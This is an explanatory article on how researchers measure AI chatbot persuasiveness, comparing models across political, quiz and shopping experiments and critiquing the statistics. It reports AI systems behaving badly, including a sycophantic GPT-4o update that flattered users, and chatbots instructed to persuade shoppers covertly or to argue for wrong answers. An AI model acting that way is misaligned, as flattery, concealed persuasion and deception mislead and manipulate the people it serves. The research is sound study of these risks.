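# How the persuasiveness of AI chatbots varies across models, styles and user traits

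## Measuring how much a chatbot persuades

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language, and they can argue for a position. Researchers study how persuasive they are with randomised experiments, in which some people talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds and other people do not. Such experiments have found average shifts of opinion of several points on a 100-point scale after about ten minutes of conversation. The size of the shift varies with the chatbot, its instructions and manner, and the person. It also varies a good deal with how researchers measure it.

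### What a chatbot consists of

The core of a chatbot is a model, which learns patterns from a very large body of text rather than following rules written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model whenever the model makes a mistake. A model's scale is the amount of computation used in this initial training.

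After initial training, post-training shapes how the model answers and behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model further on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores reflect several things, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight on each affects how the finished model talks.

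The chatbot's operator also gives it written instructions, called a system prompt, that apply to the whole conversation. In a persuasion experiment, these may be as short as "Be as persuasive as you can". The chatbot may also have product features such as web search or a memory of earlier conversations. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Those whose chatbot used their past conversations or an intake survey came to seek advice and share information differently from the rest.

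A change to any of these parts can change how persuasive the chatbot is, even if the product's name stays the same. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with new post-training. The April 2025 update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company softened the problem with a new system prompt that weekend and then went back to an earlier version, so people using "GPT-4o" met at least three different behaviours within a week. Persuasiveness can also change between versions. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, reports a clear difference between two versions of one model that had the same scale and came out seven months apart. Without a date, readers can't tell which version of "GPT-4o" a result describes.

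### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, used a design that is now common. They paid British adults to take part online. Each participant first read a policy, for instance that the UK should reach zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they supported the policy, how far they thought it was a bad idea and how far they expected it to have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second rating and combined the three into one score.

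A computer then randomly assigned each participant to a treatment or control group. People in the treatment group had a typed conversation with a chatbot instructed to win them over to the policy. The conversation had to last at least two turns and could last up to ten; the average was seven turns and nine minutes. Nobody tried to persuade people in the control group, most of whom chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs or working from home. Afterwards everybody answered the same three questions again. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average final opinion minus the control group's, in percentage points (pp).

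Without a control group, researchers cannot tell how much of the change in a person's answers came from the chatbot, because people do not give identical answers twice, and news or second thoughts can also move them. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a final difference larger than chance would produce must come from the conversation.

The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), control participants talked to the chatbot about travel. Half of the experiment's twelve topics concerned people's dealings with chatbots, and chatting with one about any subject might have shifted participants' views on those topics. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, found that opinions shifted even when the chatbot wasn't instructed to persuade. If control participants had discussed the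 same issue with a supposedly neutral chatbot, their opinions would have shifted too, and the reported effect would have been too small.

Dropouts can also bias the results. In the second British experiment, 4.9% of the people assigned to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 never gave a final opinion, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If they left because the argument annoyed them, the people who stayed would make the chatbot look more persuasive than it was. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this by assuming that no dropout's opinion had changed. The estimated effect of the unmodified GPT-4.5 fell from 11.42 to 10.95 pp. This correction is small, but it is larger than some of the reported differences between models.

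### Standard error and confidence interval: an invented example

Suppose 400 people take part, 200 in each group. All the numbers here are invented. After the experiment, the treatment group averages 58 on the 0 to 100 scale and the control group averages 50, so the persuasive effect is 8 pp. Individual answers vary widely, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 25 points in each group.

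Another 400 people would have given a slightly different result. The standard error (SE) expresses how far the estimate would typically vary from one such repetition to the next:

SE = √(25²/200 + 25²/200) = 2.5 pp

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, which here is 3.1 to 12.9 pp. If researchers ran the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This invented experiment is therefore fairly convincing evidence that the chatbot persuades, but the effect could plausibly be 4 pp or 12 pp. Researchers would need four times as many participants to halve the standard error.

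An easier way to gain precision is to adjust for people's opinions before the conversation, since these account for most of the variation in their final opinions. Among control participants in *The AI's Poker Face*, opinions before and after correlated at 0.94, where 1 is the maximum. If opinions in both invented groups were that stable, the adjustment would cut the standard error from 2.5 to about 0.85 pp and narrow the interval to roughly 6.3 to 9.7. The gain is usually smaller in practice because persuasion weakens this correlation in the treatment group.

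An effect of 8 percentage points is also only an average. It could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in five moved by 40 and the rest did not move.

### Choices that change the number

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue with American voters about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot openly took the side opposite to each participant's own. One such conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on the five-point scale participants used. This is equivalent to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also treated answers to one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as hypothetical votes, counting supporters as "yes" and everyone else, including the undecided, as "no". By that count,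 the conversation moved 21 in every 100 people.

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. A yes/no outcome counts only people who change their answer, and it counts each of them in full however little their opinion moved. A modest average shift in opinion can therefore change many answers when many people start near the threshold between yes and no, but may change almost none when most people start far from it. Average shifts and changes in yes/no answers are both reported in "percentage points", which makes them easy to confuse.

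Persuasion can be measured by behaviour as well as opinion, since someone may agree with a cause and do nothing about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had several models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, urge British participants to sign real petitions. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and pressed the button. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

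The conditions with the largest effects on opinion were not the ones with the largest effects on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. However, a correlation from 15 data points has a margin of error of roughly 0.5 either way, and the eight strategies differed little in their effect on signing (from 16.2 to 23.7 pp), leaving little variation to explain. A moderate link could therefore have gone undetected, but nobody can yet tell from opinion scores which chatbot would get more people to act.

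**Format and persistence of effects.** Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared conversations with a chatbot to a 200-word persuasive message written by one. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.94 percentage points for GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and by 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. The researchers questioned the GPT-4o participants again a month later. The table gives the effects relative to the control group, with 95% confidence intervals, for people who answered both times.

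| | At once | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 pp (8.03 to 9.57) | 3.17 pp (2.14 to 4.19) |
| Message written by GPT-4o | 6.05 pp (4.95 to 7.15) | 3.00 pp (1.51 to 4.50) |

About 36% of the conversation's effect remained after a month, and 42% in a second round of conversations on a wider set of issues. That is a durable change for a nine-minute chat. But the written message kept about half of its smaller effect, so conversation's advantage had almost disappeared. The estimated drop in that advantage is imprecise (2.84 percentage points, with an interval from 0.47 to 5.21), and the follow-up did not include GPT-4.5. Even so, a study that measured persuasion only after a month would probably find the two about equal and miss the clear advantage conversation has at first.

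In all these experiments, researchers choose the topic and pay participants to discuss it. Velez and colleagues also tested something closer to everyday use by building their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation.

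Part of the reason is that four in ten of these participants never saw the subject mentioned, but the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is presumably less persuasive than a sustained debate. The standard experiment measures the effect of a persuasive conversation once it takes place, and forecasting influence in ordinary life also requires an estimate of how often such conversations occur.

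### Persuasion and manipulation

A persuasive effect, measured as the difference between two group averages, does not show whether the chatbot persuaded by fair means. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in principle resist. Their term covers both rational persuasion, which provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine the person's own decision-making. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. To tell them apart, researchers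 have to examine what the chatbot said, for instance by checking its claims.

### Setting two studies side by side

Results from different studies in this field do not form a reliable ranking of chatbots. The open conversation about basic income moved people by 21 points and the conversation with GPT-4o by 8.8. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, which tested single messages by large language models (the kind of model inside a chatbot), reports a typical shift of 2 to 4 points out of 100. These figures do not show that the chatbot in the first experiment was more than twice as persuasive as GPT-4o.

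The 21 comes from a yes/no count, and on a 0 to 100 scale it is nearer 12. The American chatbot also argued against each participant's existing view, whereas the British chatbots argued for a fixed position that some participants already held, leaving them little room to move towards it. In the conversations for which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report both figures, the average effect was 9.4 pp for all participants and 15.2 pp for those who disagreed at the start. The American result looks smaller than the 15.2 pp effect, but this comparison does not adjust for the issue (Velez and colleagues picked basic income partly because few people have firm views on it), the country, or the participants' weeks of practice with the American service. After accounting for these differences, the American model could be either more or less persuasive than the British ones.

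Measurements can be consistent, however, when the procedure stays the same. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in three separate experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with the same questions and the same source of participants, and obtained 8.43, 8.45 and 8.62 pp. A fair comparison of chatbots also needs a fixed procedure, within a single experiment that randomly assigns participants to models.

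## Comparing models from different companies

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) randomly assigned Americans to chatbots that ran on models from four companies. They gave every model the same instructions and every participant the same questions. Their two experiments covered seven models and had 19,145 participants in total. Anthropic's Claude models had the largest average effects on the main outcome, and xAI's Grok 4 usually had the smallest. The gap between the top and bottom models is robust, but most of the ranking between them is not.

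### Seven models and two policies

The first experiment took place in August 2025, with 12,988 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The chatbots always argued against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and always argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges. If a participant already agreed with the chatbot, it was instructed to strengthen that agreement.

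Participants in the treatment groups talked to Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or Grok 4 in a chat box inside the survey. In a typical conversation of seven turns, the participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot wrote 614. About half the conversations with each model used a plain prompt, and the rest used an information prompt. The figures below average the two, although the better prompt differed between models. The control group watched an unrelated 30-second video. In the immigration half of the experiment, another 954 people watched a 43-second video in which a person argued for the policy.

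Everyone then rated the policy on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For the main analysis, Chen and colleagues counted anyone who leaned at all towards the chatbot's side as 1 and everyone else, including the undecided, as 0. Claude Sonnet 4's effect of 0.224 on immigration is therefore 22.4 percentage points.

The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants. It tested Grok 4 again, along with three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. This time the chatbot argued against each participant's view, so it supported a policy with some participants and opposed it with others. The table gives the yes/no effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

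| Company | Study 1 model | Immigration | Minimum wage | Study 2 model | Minimum wage | Both issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 (1.4) | 15.9 (1.2) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 (1.4) | 18.7 (5.1) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 (1.3) | 14.1 (1.2) | Gemini 3 | 13.6 (1.4) | 14.7 (4.2) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 19.0 (1.3) | 11.7 (1.1) | GPT-5 | 14.5 (1.4) | 15.6 (2.9) |
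| xAI | Grok 4 | 18.8 (1.3) | 12.7 (1.1) | Grok 4 | 10.7 (1.4) | 11.8 (3.0) |

The video of the human advocate raised support for the immigration policy by 13.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 20.3 for the four chatbots. The minimum wage video failed to load, so the researchers used a human result from one of their earlier experiments, reweighted to match the new participants. That gave 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The comparison would be useful to a campaign choosing between a short advertisement and a chatbot, but it doesn't test whether models argue better than people, because the advocate had less than a minute and could not answer objections.

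Claude's lower figure in the second experiment (18.7, down from 22.4) doesn't necessarily mean that it became less persuasive between versions, because the first experiment included participants who already agreed with the chatbot and the second did not. Grok 4, which appeared in both experiments under the same name, also had a smaller minimum wage effect in the second (10.7 pp, down from 12.7).

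### Testing the gap between two models

In the immigration half of Study 1, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect and Grok 4 the smallest. Each effect has its own standard error, and the usual rule for the difference between two independent estimates is to square the standard errors, add them and take the square root:

Difference = 22.4 − 18.8 = 3.6 pp

Rough SE = √(1.4² + 1.3²) = 1.9 pp

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 7.3 percentage points. It just includes zero, so by this calculation the two models could be equally persuasive.

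However, this standard error is too large, because the two estimates are not independent. Both come from subtracting the same control group's average, and that average cancels out when one effect is subtracted from the other:

(Claude − control) − (Grok − control) = Claude − Grok

If the control group happened to contain unusually many opponents of the policy, both models would look more persuasive than they are by the same amount. Chance variation in the control group therefore doesn't affect the gap between the models, but the rough formula includes it twice.

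The published group sizes show roughly how much to take out. About 1,000 people discussed immigration with each model, and the control group had about 2,000. The squared standard error of an average shrinks in proportion to the size of the group, so a control group twice as large as a model's group contributes about a third of the squared standard error of that model's effect. Removing that third leaves:

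SE = √(⅔ × (1.4² + 1.3²)) ≈ 1.6 pp

The interval is now about 0.5 to 6.7 percentage points, which excludes zero. Researchers who have the raw data can compare the two models' groups directly instead.

A second correction works in the opposite direction. Claude and Grok are an obvious pair to test only because they came first and last. Even if all four models were equally persuasive, chance would put one at the top and one at the bottom, and the gap between them would tend to be larger than the gap between two models picked in advance. Tukey's range test allows for this by requiring the top and bottom of four groups to differ by about 2.57 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96, to be statistically significant. On immigration, that threshold is about 4.0 pp, which is more than the observed gap of 3.6 pp.

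The immigration result alone thus does not quite pass Tukey's test. But Claude also led Grok by 3.2 pp in the minimum wage half of the experiment, which had different participants. Averaging the two issues, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a lead of about 3.4 pp with a standard error of 1.0, which passes the test comfortably.

Study 2's results are consistent with this. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Grok 4 by 6.0 percentage points (16.7 vs. 10.7), with a rough standard error of 2.0. The control group was at most about twice the size of each model's group, so removing its contribution to the standard error lowers it to 1.6 or less. The lead is therefore at least 3.7 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance or to the choice of an extreme pair.

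The last column of the table seems to contradict this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Grok 4 by 6.9 pp when both issues are combined, but the rough formula gives a standard error of 5.9. The standard error is so large because Chen and colleagues combined the results with a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that the true effect differs between combinations of issue and side and includes that variation in the standard error. This makes sense for predicting how persuasive Claude would be on a new issue, but it is misleading for comparing two models, because a combination on which people are hard to persuade is hard for every model.

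A better approach is to compare the models within each combination and average the gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was ahead of Grok 4 in all four combinations, by 2.2, 12.3, 6.0 and 6.8 pp. The weighted average gap is 6.7 pp, with a standard error of at most 1.5 pp.

Ranking four models involves six pairwise comparisons, and the data are clear on only some of them. In Study 1, Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-4.1 by about 3.9 pp across the two issues, with a standard error of 1.0, which is a clear gap. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 1.7 pp, with the same standard error. In Study 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 by 2.2 pp on the minimum wage, which is less than two standard errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were 0.9 pp apart, too close to tell which is more persuasive.

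### How the coding of answers changes the order

Whether GPT-4.1 or Grok 4 was more persuasive about the minimum wage depends on how the same answers are coded. Grok 4 had the larger effect on the yes/no outcome (12.7 percentage points, against 11.7 for GPT-4.1), but GPT-4.1 had the larger effect on the original five-point scale (0.518 points, against 0.460 for Grok 4).

As in the basic income experiment, the yes/no outcome counts only people who switch from one answer to the other. GPT-4.1 must have produced relatively more shifts within the same answer, such as from "strongly agree" to "agree" with a higher minimum wage. Whether that makes it more persuasive depends on the purpose. Only switches matter in a referendum, but a campaign that wants to soften its opponents over several months might care about any shift.

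Neither gap is large, though. The yes/no difference of 1.0 pp is smaller than its standard error of about 1.3, and the difference on the scale is about 1.7 standard errors. Most likely, the two models were too close to rank and a small change in method was enough to reverse their order.

Claude's first place is also less certain than it looks in the table. On the five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.572) came third for the minimum wage in Study 2, behind GPT-5 (0.629) and Gemini 3 (0.577) and ahead of Grok 4 (0.452). The standard errors range from 0.06 to 0.15, so this order is no more certain than the one in the table.

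Grok 4's ranking was more consistent. The models were compared on two issues in Study 1 and four combinations of issue and side in Study 2, with two outcome measures for each. Grok 4 came last in eleven of these twelve comparisons, and the exception is the minimum wage result where it narrowly beat GPT-4.1. The best-supported finding of these experiments is therefore that Grok 4 was less persuasive than its competitors. Claude was probably the most persuasive on the yes/no outcome, but this is less certain.

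Chen and colleagues registered their plan to use the yes/no outcome before collecting the data, so they did not choose it because it made Claude look good. When a study has no such plan, a ranking that appears under only one way of coding the outcome deserves suspicion.

### Message length, refusals and dropouts

Models also differ in how much they write, and a longer conversation might be more persuasive just because it contains more arguments. In Study 2, GPT-5 wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 769, Grok 4 wrote 579 and Gemini 3 wrote 562. In Study 1, the medians were 648 words for Grok 4, 644 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 534 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A technical fault prevented the researchers from recording GPT-4.1's conversations.

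Models that wrote more were not consistently more persuasive. In Study 1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 wrote almost exactly the same amount, but Claude was clearly more persuasive. GPT-5 wrote about 40% more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without doing better on the yes/no outcome, and Gemini 3 was more persuasive than Grok 4 with slightly fewer words. Something besides length must make some models more persuasive than others. Length could still affect how persuasive each model is, since nobody assigned the models to write more or less. GPT-5, for example, might have done worse if it had written half as much.

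The ranking reflects what the models said when they tried to persuade, because they almost never declined to argue. In Study 1 every chatbot carried out the task in every conversation, and in Study 2 the only exception was one conversation in which Claude laid out both sides instead. A model that refuses to argue could score badly, so a topic that provokes more refusals might change the ranking.

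Dropouts are a smaller concern in Study 1 than in some experiments. About 2.0% of Claude's participants gave no final opinion, compared with about 1.4% for the other models and 0.25% in the control group. Counting dropouts as people who did not change their minds would lower Claude's effect relative to the other models by about 0.1 pp, which is far too little to account for its lead over Grok 4.

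### A shopping experiment that found no clear differences

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a very different task and found no significant difference between any two models. The 2,012 participants, all regular readers of e-books, chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, believing they could keep it. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five models. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 came from American companies, and Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2 came from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

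The assistants followed different rules in each of four groups. In one, they showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In another, they actively promoted the sponsored book. In the third, they did the same, but participants got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. In the last, they were told to persuade participants without letting them notice. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose a sponsored book. Random choice would give 20%.

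| Model | Shown first only | Persuasion | Persuasion with labels | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.7 | 47.6 | 60.0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.5 | 67.9 | 55.6 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.0 | 62.5 | 48.7 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 25.9 | 64.2 | 52.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 21.0 | 63.7 | 60.5 | 48.1 |
| All models | 26.8 | 61.2 | 55.5 | 40.7 |

Active persuasion raised the share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points compared with only showing that book first. Differences between models are much less clear. Under concealed persuasion, that share ranged from 28.7% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but after a correction for multiple comparisons, no pair of models differed significantly under any set of rules. Salvi and colleagues take this to suggest that the ability to persuade shoppers belongs to current leading models "as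 a class".

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The experiment had about 400 people under each set of rules, a number chosen to detect a difference of about 10 pp between sets of rules. Splitting each 400 among five models leaves 78 to 82 people per cell of the table; GPT-5.2 had 81 under concealed persuasion. With groups of this size, the standard error of the difference between two models is almost 8 pp. The true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 22 pp, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. The experiment would usually miss a 10 pp difference between two models, which is larger than any gap between average model effects in the political experiments.

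Correcting for multiple comparisons makes differences between models even harder to detect. Salvi and colleagues compared all ten pairs of five models under four sets of rules, making 40 comparisons. Gemini 3 Pro led DeepSeek v3.2 by 21.9 pp under concealed persuasion (95% interval 6.9 to 36.8). The p-value, meaning the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equal, was 0.004. But about two of the 40 comparisons would have a p-value below 0.05 even if all the models were equal, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results. This raised the p-value to 0.144.

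The correction is reasonable, since anyone who searches 40 pairs for a large gap will probably find one. But it is meant for deciding which particular pairs differ, and finding no such pair is weak evidence that all five models are alike.

A single test of whether the five models differ at all avoids most of this problem. A chi-squared test, which compares the number of sponsored choices with the number expected if every model had the same rate, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for concealed persuasion, 0.07 for ordinary persuasion and 0.5 for persuasion with labels. Combining the three tests gives about 0.02, which is modest evidence that the models differ. This calculation was done on the published counts after the results were known, so it is a reason to run a larger experiment and not a finding to rely on.

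The order of the models changed with the kind of persuasion. Gemini 3 Pro was the most successful under concealed persuasion and the least successful with labels, while GPT-5.2 came last under ordinary persuasion and nearly first with labels. Averaged over the three kinds of persuasion, the rates ranged from 47% for GPT-5.2 to 57% for Qwen3 235B, and a test of those averages gave a p-value of about 0.1. Some models may be better at subtle persuasion and others at open persuasion, or the order may be mostly noise.

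The raw rates also don't isolate the effect of persuasion. Even when the assistant had no instruction to persuade, 37.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's users chose a sponsored book, compared with 21.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Relative to these baselines, concealed persuasion raised the rate by about 30 percentage points for Gemini and only 5 for Claude. These increases are even less precise than the raw rates because each is a difference between two small groups. DeepSeek v3.2's rate under concealed persuasion has an interval from 18.7% to 38.8%, which includes the 20% expected from random choice, so the experiment does not show that this model could persuade covertly.

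### What it would take to show that two models are equal

Showing that two models are equally persuasive requires a different test from showing that they differ. No experiment can establish that a difference is exactly zero, so the researcher first decides what difference would be too small to matter, say 5 pp. The models count as equivalent only if the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5. (The convention is to use a 90% interval for this test, because it checks the two limits separately.)

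Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 fail this test by a wide margin. Under concealed persuasion, Claude was ahead by 9.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.0 to 24.3, so the data are compatible with Claude being slightly worse, equal, or far better. The table shows roughly how many people per model researchers would need to answer various questions about a pair with an 80% chance of success, assuming that about 40% of people choose a sponsored book. It does not correct for testing several pairs.

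| Question | People per model |
|---|---|
| Do the models differ, if the true difference is 20 pp? | about 95 |
| Do they differ, if the true difference is 10 pp? | about 380 |
| Do they differ, if the true difference is 5 pp? | about 1,500 |
| Are they equivalent to within 5 pp, if they are truly equal? | about 1,650 |

The shopping experiment had about 80 people per group, too few to answer even the first of these questions. Chen and colleagues had about 1,000 people per model on each issue in their first study, and adjusting for people's earlier opinions made their estimates more precise. This is partly why they could detect a gap of 3 or 4 pp between Claude and Grok, while the shopping experiment found no statistically significant difference despite a gap of 22 pp. The two sets of findings are compatible, because moderate differences between models would produce both.

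### Two models in two separate studies

A third study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), compared models with people who earned money for persuading. It did not compare the models with each other, though it can easily leave the impression that one is more persuasive than another. (Other researchers often cite an earlier version as Schoenegger et al.) Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and were paid for correct answers. On each question, a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Other quiz takers answered alone.

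The first experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version). It assigned 354 quiz takers to Claude, 354 to human persuaders and 180 to take the quiz alone. The researchers then ran a second experiment with DeepSeek v3. It included solo quiz takers but no human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment on the question types used in both experiments.

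| Result, in percentage points | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 |
|---|---|---|
| How often people chose the persuader's answer, compared with human persuaders | +7.6 | +3.2 |
| Correct answers after truthful persuasion, compared with working alone | +12.2 | +8.3 |
| Correct answers after deceptive persuasion, compared with working alone | −15.1 | −17.5 |

Claude's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant and DeepSeek's was not (p = 0.073), but this doesn't show that Claude is more persuasive than DeepSeek, because two nearly equal results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Claude's advantage was 4.4 pp larger than DeepSeek's, with a rough standard error of 2.3 pp and a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 9.0 pp, which includes zero.

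This comparison would not be fair even if the standard error were much smaller. Liu and colleagues did not randomly assign people between Claude and DeepSeek, and they note that their design does not compare the models directly. The questions also differed, with forecasts in Claude's quiz and questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories in DeepSeek's.

Which model seems more persuasive also depends on the measure. Claude raised people's accuracy more when it argued for the truth, but DeepSeek lowered it more when it argued for a falsehood. This may be partly because people working alone got 75.3% of the questions right in DeepSeek's experiment and 70.2% in Claude's, so DeepSeek had less room to raise accuracy and more room to lower it.

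The study is more informative about the difference between truthful and deceptive persuasion. In deceptive persuasion, Claude beat the human persuaders by 10.3 pp and DeepSeek beat them by 6.5 pp. In truthful persuasion, Claude's lead was 3.5 pp and DeepSeek's was a non-significant 2.1 pp. People already knew many of the right answers, which left truthful persuaders little room to change their minds, so an experiment that tested only truthful persuasion could make two unequal persuaders look the same.

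Persuasiveness also depends on the length of the conversation. On the first question, Claude was about 13 percentage points more successful than the human persuaders, and DeepSeek about 7. Claude's success rate then fell by about 1.0 point with each further question and DeepSeek's by 0.8, while the human persuaders' rate stayed level. The decline was mostly in deceptive persuasion. After firmly resisting one of Claude's wrong answers, quiz takers accepted 60.5% of its later suggestions, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was almost no such drop for human persuaders. A one-question comparison would therefore overstate how persuasive these models are over a longer conversation. It could also rank two models differently than a longer comparison would, if people lose trust in one faster than in the other.

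### Results for models that companies have since replaced

All the models in these three studies came out before 2026, and newer versions have replaced them all. Anthropic followed Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. OpenAI moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, then to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Google followed Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI followed Grok 4 with Grok 4.1, and DeepSeek followed v3 with v3.2. Several of these successors are also out of date. Salvi and colleagues sorted their shopping conversations by persuasive strategy a few weeks after the experiment, using newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than the ones their participants had talked to.

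The results can't be generalized to all of a company's models either. Each company offers several models at once, and Chen and colleagues tested only one from each company at a time. In August 2025, Anthropic also sold the larger Claude Opus 4, and Google also sold the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The finding that Claude is more persuasive than Grok covers only Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, tested on two American policies with two prompts.

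It is unclear whether Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew when Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5. The lead was about 3.4 pp in the first study and 6.7 pp in the second, but the 3.3 pp increase has a standard error of up to 1.8 pp. The second study also included only people who initially disagreed with the chatbot, and any gap between models may be wider among them.

Grok 4's presence in both studies is still useful because it gives a fixed point for comparison. If an old model's effect changes in a new experiment, the participants or the procedure must have changed, and researchers need to account for that when interpreting the newer models' results. This works only while the company offers the old version unaltered, so researchers who want to track persuasiveness over several years may do better to use a model whose files they can download and keep.

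## Separating model size from post-training

Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 differ in pretraining data, scale and post-training, which neither Anthropic nor xAI fully describes. An experiment comparing them can show which is more persuasive but not why. The reason matters for forecasting. If persuasiveness comes mainly from scale, the most persuasive chatbots will belong to the few companies that can afford the largest models, and each generation should be more persuasive than the last. If it comes mainly from post-training, a small model could catch up with a large one.

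To separate the effects of model size and post-training, researchers need models that differ in only one of them. Commercial products rarely come in such sets, but some companies publish the files of their models, often in several sizes and without any post-training. Researchers can download these open models and give them all the same post-training.

### An earlier study of single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, first tried to separate size from post-training with written messages. They gave open models of many sizes the same short training in following instructions, and added two commercial models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. The 24 models wrote 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues. In April and May 2024, 25,982 US adults read one of these messages, a message by a human researcher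 or nothing, and then gave their opinion on the issue.

Messages from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. The researchers measured size by the number of parameters, which are the adjustable connection strengths inside a model. The effect rose by 1.26 pp (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each unit of the natural logarithm of that number, which is easier to read after conversion:

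Twice the parameters: 1.26 × ln 2 ≈ 0.9 pp

Ten times the parameters: 1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 pp

Because this relationship is logarithmic, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds as much persuasion as going from 100 billion to 1,000 billion. Each further point of persuasion therefore requires a much larger increase in parameters than the one before.

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the commercial models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or less. But their trend line implies a difference of 2.9 percentage points, which is half the average effect. Their conclusion relies more on comparisons between individual models. For example, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. With roughly a thousand readers per model, though, such a comparison could easily miss a difference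 of 2 or 3 points.

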